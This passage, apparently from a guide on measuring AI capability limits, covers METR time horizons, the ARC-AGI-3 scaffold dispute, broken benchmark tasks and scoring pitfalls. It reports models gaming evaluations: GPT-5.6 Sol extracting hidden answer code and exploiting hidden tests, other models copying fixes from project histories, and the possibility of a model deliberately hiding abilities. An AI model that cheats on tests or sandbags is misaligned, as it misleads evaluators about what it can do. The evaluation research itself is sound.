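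The second error can be large. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test runs, and the evaluator decides that 30 of the failures were spurious and counts them as successes, for a score of 70%. A closer review finds that 10 of those 30 were reasoning errors, which lowers the score to 60%. In the other 20, the agent gave up before it reached the hard part of the task. If it would have solved only half of those once the cause was fixed, the correct score is 50%.

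Counting a run as a success despite a spurious fault assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. METR also allows the evaluator to fix the fault and either rerun the task or continue from the same point, which takes more work but shows what happens next. Its guidelines also limit which faults in the model's behaviour the evaluator can call spurious. A non-expert in the field should be able to spot and correct the fault, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. An outsider can then check the classifications against the test records.

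### The UK checklist

The checklist that UK AISI published in July 2025 focuses more on whether a particular technique works. Researchers following it choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and keep test material from leaking into development. They check that the model is using its tools properly, fix obvious failures, and try promising prompting techniques before concluding that better prompts won't improve performance further. They also record techniques that made no difference, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. UK AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats some of this guidance as provisional.

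METR's procedure scores one model, and the UK checklist helps a team learn which methods to include in such a procedure, but neither explains how to compare two models that work best with different prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring answers in the same way. Evaluators should use identical prompts and settings when studying the effect of a particular prompt, but can vary them between models to find each one's best performance. The guide also recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

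### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize wanted to know how models perform on tasks nobody has prepared them for, so it gave them no tools and no scaffold designed for the games. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had managed much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

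OpenAI changed the settings to keep Sol's reasoning and to use compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is unreliable because the Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's semi-private games, and Sol did worse on those than on the public ones when it used the original scaffold.

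The article also includes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less even.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two setups. Its standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction.

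| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
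| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

With the standard scaffold, Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort, although Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. Extra computing cannot explain the adapter's advantage, because when both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

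The widely quoted 99.9% is the highest of six results. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column may be due to chance. "About 98%" would be a fairer summary, and it leaves the gap between the scaffolds almost unchanged.

The dispute is over which score describes the model. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the technology site's earlier coverage on this point and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. It argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. OpenAI had already argued in its post about Sol that tests should use the same settings as its products, because it trains its models to work with those settings.

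ARC Prize now reports both numbers because, in its view, they measure different things, which seems right. The standard scaffold is better for comparing companies' models, though a common setup can suit some models better than others. The adapter result is better evidence of what Astra can do in these games. TNW's distinction between the system and the model is weaker than it looks because, as the article acknowledges, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. The 62.7% also comes from a model inside a scaffold, one that discards reasoning OpenAI's products would keep.

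### Studies that leave out the setup

Readers could argue about Astra's scores because ARC Prize published the scaffold, reasoning effort and cost of each run. Academic papers often report much less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details from every abstract and from the full text of about 4,800 papers.

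Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when testing took place. Among those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with no reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and newspapers and policy papers repeat the claim without the details.

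The audit also found that the best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index than the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. That gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about nine months earlier.

But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may be more careful in other ways, or the estimated dates may be too late. Either way, the typical lag could be much smaller than the headline figure. The finding about missing details is stronger because it doesn't depend on those estimates.

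Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setup. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors that covers details such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompts.

### When nobody can grade the answers

The methods so far assume that someone can tell whether a new prompt or scaffold has improved the answers. When no human can solve or check a problem, the evaluator has to elicit what the model knows without having the correct answer. One approach is to train the model on easy questions with known answers and hope that the effect carries over to hard ones. Another, which needs no known answers, is to look for judgements that are consistent with one another, for example by requiring the model to treat a statement and its opposite differently.

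Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on questions whose answers the researchers knew but kept from the methods. They made the tests more realistic in three ways:

- They added a distraction that had nothing to do with the truth, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Methods often picked up on the distraction instead of on correctness.
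- They made one kind of example rare in the training set. In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, for example, 99% or all of the training examples were safe.
- They mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether a method would be confident only about the mathematics.

No method did reliably well on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used Llama models from 2024, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first, so stronger models may do better. The results still show that a method can score well on a tidy test set and then extract something other than the model's best judgement elsewhere, and an evaluator without an answer key might not notice.

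### Knowing when to stop

Even with perfect grading, no test shows that elicitation is complete. Evaluators who stop when more effort brings little improvement can underestimate a model, because a plateau with one method is little evidence of what other methods would achieve. Astra's results are an example. With the standard scaffold, raising the reasoning effort from high to extra high added 4.5 points, and raising it to the maximum added another 3.4. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have put the model's limit somewhere in the 60s. A change in how the scaffold handled memory then raised the score above 96% at every level of effort.

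Claude Opus 5 may be a similar case. Its official score on ARC-AGI-3 is 30.2%, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score with the company's own scaffold, and TNW reports that a scaffold from Nvidia also cleared every level. The Strands result comes from a vendor advertising its own product, and it would mean less if the scaffold's designers had studied the games beforehand. But if these results hold up, the official score was far below what the model could do with a scaffold.

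Evaluators can learn more from records of the failed runs than from the score. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would improve performance. If most failed runs ended because the agent ran out of budget or misused a tool, more elicitation will probably help. If the agent had everything it needed and kept making the same reasoning mistake, the case for stopping is stronger, though a new technique could still improve performance.

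METR suggests having a second team try to improve substantially on the first team's score. If the second team fails, that is useful evidence, especially if it had more time or different expertise. But both teams may know the same techniques, and neither may be able to bring out an ability the model is deliberately hiding.

In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set the more modest goal of establishing reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within the available budget. Even that requires knowing how quickly the returns to more elicitation diminish, which Open Philanthropy listed as an open question. It also asked which advances in technique should prompt evaluators to retest a released model. Meanwhile, evaluators can report what they tried, how much time and money they spent, and how much the last round of work improved the score. Readers can then roughly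 estimate how much further a better-funded team might get, but the estimate can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a better scaffold.

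## Deciding what counts as success

After the runs finish, the evaluator has to decide which ones succeeded. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated 50% time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on this decision, because Sol often cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that exposed details of the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

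### Runs that cheat

| How METR scored cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. The model didn't do the work, and someone who needs working software gains nothing from an answer copied out of the grading files. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Like a refusal, cheating partly reflects what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, so counting it as failure can underestimate the upper limit of the model's ability.

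Discarding the runs in which the model cheated treats those tasks as if it had never attempted them. That is fair if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. But if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, which seems likely, the remaining runs will make it look more capable than it is.

An evaluator who counts cheating as success accepts every pass the test records. Finding and exploiting a flaw also requires skill, and an evaluator worried about computer intrusions may want to credit that skill. But METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. If the intended work takes a person ten hours and the model reads the answer from a hidden file, its success is no evidence that it can do ten-hour tasks.

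Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs, and 70% if they count cheating as success. If the evaluator caught every case of cheating, the share of tasks the model could have solved honestly is between 30% (none of the four) and 70% (all four).

METR does not consider any of its three figures for Sol robust. They depend heavily on which runs it identified as cheating and how it treated them. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, far below the figure of over 270 hours.

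Even Sol's rank depends on how cheating is scored. With cheating counted as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

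A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon because long tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's original task set, points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons for much of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of the six lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Its measured horizon was 59 minutes, and changing the verdict on one or two of the long tasks could have moved that number noticeably. METR has since enlarged the set, but Sol's results show that the same problem now affects longer tasks.

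Closing the loophole and running the task again would be more informative than any of these scoring rules. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help. Either remedy could fail, because the model may find another way to cheat.

### Tasks that reject correct work

An honest attempt can also fail because the test is wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a description of a real software bug and the code as it was before a human fixed it. Hidden tests then check the model's proposed change to the code. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

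The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They judged 59.4% of the 138 so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

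Most of the faults were tests that required details missing from the description. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another problem, the description covered one bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two more.

The 59.4% applies only to problems o3 had trouble with. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. The true share of faulty problems may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, and tests that are too lenient would mostly be among those o3 passed.

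OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who had independently audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

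Errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, turned out to be much more common than its makers first thought. Epoch AI first re-reviewed a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check the set, and in June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together these made up 42% of the original 350.

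Such errors can be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written before the correction, allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach. Since 42% of the problems had errors, faulty problems could account for everything that seemed out of reach.

### The ceiling that broken tasks create

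Suppose 4% of the tasks in a set are impossible to pass. Even a model that passes all the others scores only 96%. If the broken tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels, its score is below 99% even on the easiest tasks, so an evaluator can't find the difficulty at which success falls below 99%.

If *d* is the share of impossible tasks and *p* is the model's success rate on the sound ones, the observed score is (1 − *d*) × *p*. The table shows the *p* a model needs to reach three thresholds.

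| Impossible tasks | Highest possible score | Needed for a score of 50% | Needed for 80% | Needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 1% | 99% | 50.5% | 80.8% | 100% |
| 4% | 96% | 52.1% | 83.3% | Out of reach |
| 16.4% | 83.6% | 59.8% | 95.7% | Out of reach |
| 30% | 70% | 71.4% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

A few broken tasks hardly affect a 50% threshold but rule out using a very high one, which is one reason METR gives for not publishing a 99% time horizon. Broken tasks also distort the result more when they are concentrated among the hardest tasks. The success rate then drops where the evaluator expects to find the model's limit, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the broken tasks or the model's limit caused the drop.

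Scores on real benchmarks sometimes exceed this ceiling. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, although about 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some faults make a task easier. OpenAI's engineers most often blamed tests that checked too little, and so let incomplete fixes pass, in 9.4% of the set. If models passed all of those tasks and none of the other broken ones, the highest possible score would still be about 75%.

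Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests reviewers thought would reject correct work. They may have guessed what the tests required, or already known the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a problem that required a parameter the task didn't mention, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check for leaked answers.

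### Partial credit

On a long task, an agent may do nearly everything right and still not finish. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 desktop computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, including an email that arrives while it is working. The tasks average 27 checkpoints each, and the grader checks the computer's final state against all of them.

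The benchmark has two scores, which *RSIAgent* (2026) defines as follows. If *sᵢ* is the credit earned on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and *N* is the number of tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

An agent that earns 1, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks has a partial score of 70% and a binary score of 33%. Researchers also need a rule for scoring tasks that never ran properly. In the *RSIAgent* experiments, the setup failed on one of the 82 tasks, and the researchers gave it zero in both scores, so no agent could score above 98.8%.

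Claude Opus 4.8 had the best binary score in *OSWorld 2.0*, completing 20.6% of the tasks, and a partial-credit score of 54.8%. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned an average of about 43% of the credit. Under binary scoring, a small error can fail a whole task. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints, it will pass them all only 25% of the time. On the longest tasks, binary scores fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high, so the estimate of the agents' limit depends on which score is used.

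The choice between binary and partial scoring can also reverse a ranking. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a binary score of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for Qwen-CUA-Max. The model is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on completed tasks and slightly behind on partial credit. Its binary lead is less than one task out of 108, and the two teams may have used different settings, so it is sensible to treat the models as about equal.

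Binary scoring suits work that nobody will check or finish after the agent, since a half-completed expense claim won't be reimbursed. Partial credit is better for comparing agents on tasks none of them can complete, and for work that a person will take over. But a partial-credit score depends on how the test's designers weight the checkpoints, and an agent can earn credit for easy steps without being close to finishing.

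Each checkpoint is also another place where scoring can go wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a grader that checks only the places along the way. An agent could submit a driving route and get credit. To find such loopholes, and correct answers that the grader would reject, the team had people complete the tasks and studied runs from several strong agents.

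### Passing the tests and being usable

Automatic tests can also pass work that isn't ready to use. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and judged that none of the patches was ready to be added to the project.

Four of the 15 patches had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that patches that passed would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole task. By that estimate, the model had saved much of the work, but none of the four patches met the projects' unusually demanding standards.

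In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, about half the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

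The adjustment was necessary because human graders are imperfect too. When the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, scores from the automatic tests were about 24 points higher than scores from the maintainers, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

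METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automatic tests. In a check of 27 bugs, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit suggests that the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject valid patches more often than that. If so, the real gap is somewhat smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear, because so many of the patches that passed were unacceptable.

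The scoring rule had an even larger effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so neither number is precise, but METR considers the large difference well supported. It does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after feedback, and better prompts might fix many of the style problems.

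Human review also needs a pass mark. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who spent two days grading AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal might accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the final scores were uncertain. Such grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators are tempted to automate it.

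### When longer answers score higher

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) tested four language models on 263 written tasks covering 35 job skills. They graded the answers with a formula because a language model might favour its own answers. An answer could earn up to 3 points for completeness, 3 for depth, 2 for the quality of its reasoning and 2 as a bonus adjusted for difficulty. The formula relied on features such as length, structure and keywords, and didn't check whether the answer was correct.

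All four models scored higher on harder tasks. The average scores were 53.2 out of 100 on easy tasks, 59.0 on medium ones and 61.0 on hard ones. Jadhav and Danve acknowledge that this is an artefact, because harder tasks drew longer, more structured answers, which earned more points. The difficulty bonus may also have contributed, since it was worth up to 20 points and the average rose by only 7.8 from easy to hard tasks.

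An evaluator can't locate a model's limit with scores that rise as the tasks get harder. The study's scoring formula also makes its comparison between skills doubtful. Mathematics and programming scored well above the other skills, but the formula gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics answers and for code in programming answers. Reading comprehension ranked second from last, perhaps because good answers to its questions can be short.

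A steady rise in scores as tasks get harder is easy to notice. But a formula that rewarded length less strongly might only flatten the decline, making the model seem to handle hard tasks better than it does. Before using such a formula, an evaluator can test it on a long, well-organised wrong answer and a short right one. If the wrong answer scores higher, the formula isn't measuring success.

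## Fitting a success curve and reading off a limit

Once the runs are scored, the evaluator has a success rate for each task but still has to find the difficulty at which the model begins to fail. There is rarely a clean break, since a model may solve one task that takes a person six hours and fail another that takes forty minutes. Evaluators therefore fit a smooth success curve to all the results and report the difficulty at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. METR's time horizon is the best-known limit of this kind.

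### From runs to a curve

METR runs a model on each task several times, usually six or eight, and scores each run as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The curve gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log₂(*t* / *h*)))

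The 50% time horizon is *h*. When a task takes a human that long, the logarithm is zero and the model's chance of success is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty and a separate slope for each model instead of each task.

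METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. Its set of about 230 tasks contains some 80 families of similar tasks, so the tasks are not all independent, and a large family could dominate the fit. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

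To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its results, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and sees how widely the horizons vary. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the set, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times.

With *h* and β, the evaluator can calculate the horizon for any success rate *p*:

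*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(ln 2 / β)

METR writes both formulas with natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5 were a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. METR has since revised them, but they show how the curve works. Putting the 80% horizon into the first formula gives

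β × log₂(137 / 25) = ln 4

The left side is β × 2.454 and the right side is 1.386, so β is about 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by exp(−0.565), or about 0.57.

| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

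The middle rows are the best supported, because METR had many tasks of those lengths and GPT-5 both passed and failed a good share of them. The eight-hour figure is much less well supported, because at the time METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for six of them. The 16-hour figure depends on even fewer tasks.

The 99% horizon of about half a minute has a different weakness, which is that it comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, even though METR has plenty of very short tasks. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If GPT-5 failed one in 200 tasks however easy they were, and the rest of the curve stayed the same, its 99% horizon would drop from 29 seconds to about 12. If it failed one in 100, it would have no 99% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because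 measuring it would take many more short tasks, which are hard to design and time.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on an enlarged set of tasks. The estimate rose from 138 minutes (interval 68 to 281) to 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480), although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such revisions mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to new testing software.

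### What "50%" and "80%" mean

A model's chance of success varies between tasks, even among those as long as its 50% horizon. Near its horizon, GPT-5 was inconsistent on only about a third of the tasks, and it either always solved or always failed each of the others. The horizon measures how long the work would take a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

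"80% success" is ambiguous because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 95%, 80% and 20% of the time on three tasks that each take a person an hour. Its chance of success is 80% on the task of medium difficulty, but 65% on a task picked at random from the three. Moss draws this distinction in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly based on success at a task of medium difficulty, which would explain his claim that they are far too long.

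METR's fitted curve should be much closer to the success rate on a random task of a given length than to the rate on a typical one. Length is the only property of a task in METR's formula, and METR fits the formula to the results of easy and hard tasks alike. If a model never solves a third of the tasks at some length, those failures lower the curve at that length. METR's own checks also suggest that its 80% horizons are, if anything, too short.

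### How easy tasks change the limit on hard ones

One reason the fitted curve can be shallow is that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. With GPT-5's slope of 0.565, the logistic curve predicts about a one in 1,550 chance of failure on a one-second task. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the chance would be one in 445,000. A failure on such a task is so improbable under the steeper curve that the fitting procedure produces a shallower one, and a few of these failures can flatten the whole curve.

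METR tested how much failures on short tasks affect the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6. It changed the data so that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the only change was better results on easy tasks.

Suppose we know that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks but have little data on longer ones. The curve reaches 50% at 5.2 hours if the slope is 1, and at 11 hours if it is 0.565. A strong model's 50% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope, because most of its results come from tasks shorter than the horizon.

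A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had the same effect. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It tended to raise the horizons of weak models. Most of their results are failures on tasks longer than the horizon, so a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at too short a task length.

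METR then tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve, including a simple moving average and one that never predicts more than 99.5% success. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than the published ones.

To see which curve predicted best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the results it had left out. The best predictor was a logistic curve with a single slope for all models, which makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon. METR's data are therefore too noisy to show much about whether one model's success falls off faster than another's, and an 80% horizon that is unusually long for a model's 50% horizon may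 be due to chance.

### What happens at the ceiling

An evaluator can find a model's limit only if the task set contains enough tasks that the model fails. METR's January 2026 set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. As models improved, the uncertainty intervals around their time horizons widened, mostly at the upper end.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper bound divided by estimate |
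|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The first five rows are METR's estimates from before the March correction. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* explains that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left little evidence of an upper limit on its ability. When METR resamples its data to calculate the interval, some of the samples omit most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. With few failures to bring it down, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The upper bound of 66 hours is more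 than twice the length of any task in the set.

Individual tasks also matter more at this end. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. When METR dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. Almost all of the fall, nearly five hours, came from a few machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar work elsewhere.

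Analysts could defend several other choices, and nearly all of them would have given Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12 hours |
| Treat every human time over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use the lowest of the reasonable alternative curves | about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
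| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours |

Adding up all the reductions would be wrong, because the first correction and the one for errors in human times overlap. Both deal with long tasks whose recorded times are probably too high. Every figure in the table is roughly within the published interval, but since the alternatives lower the estimate, the true horizon on these tasks was more likely below 12 hours than above it. METR believes the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than any of these decisions.

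In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. An estimate at that level shows that the model solves most of METR's tasks, but not how far beyond 16 hours it could go. The later test of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same limit.

### Longer tasks and the rate of growth

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 forum post by a METR employee, predicted that METR's evaluators might struggle to build software tasks long enough to keep measuring agents' horizons through the end of the year. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. Because these projects were very precisely specified, they are weak evidence about ordinary tasks of that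 length, but they suggested that the existing tasks were becoming too short to measure the agents' horizons.

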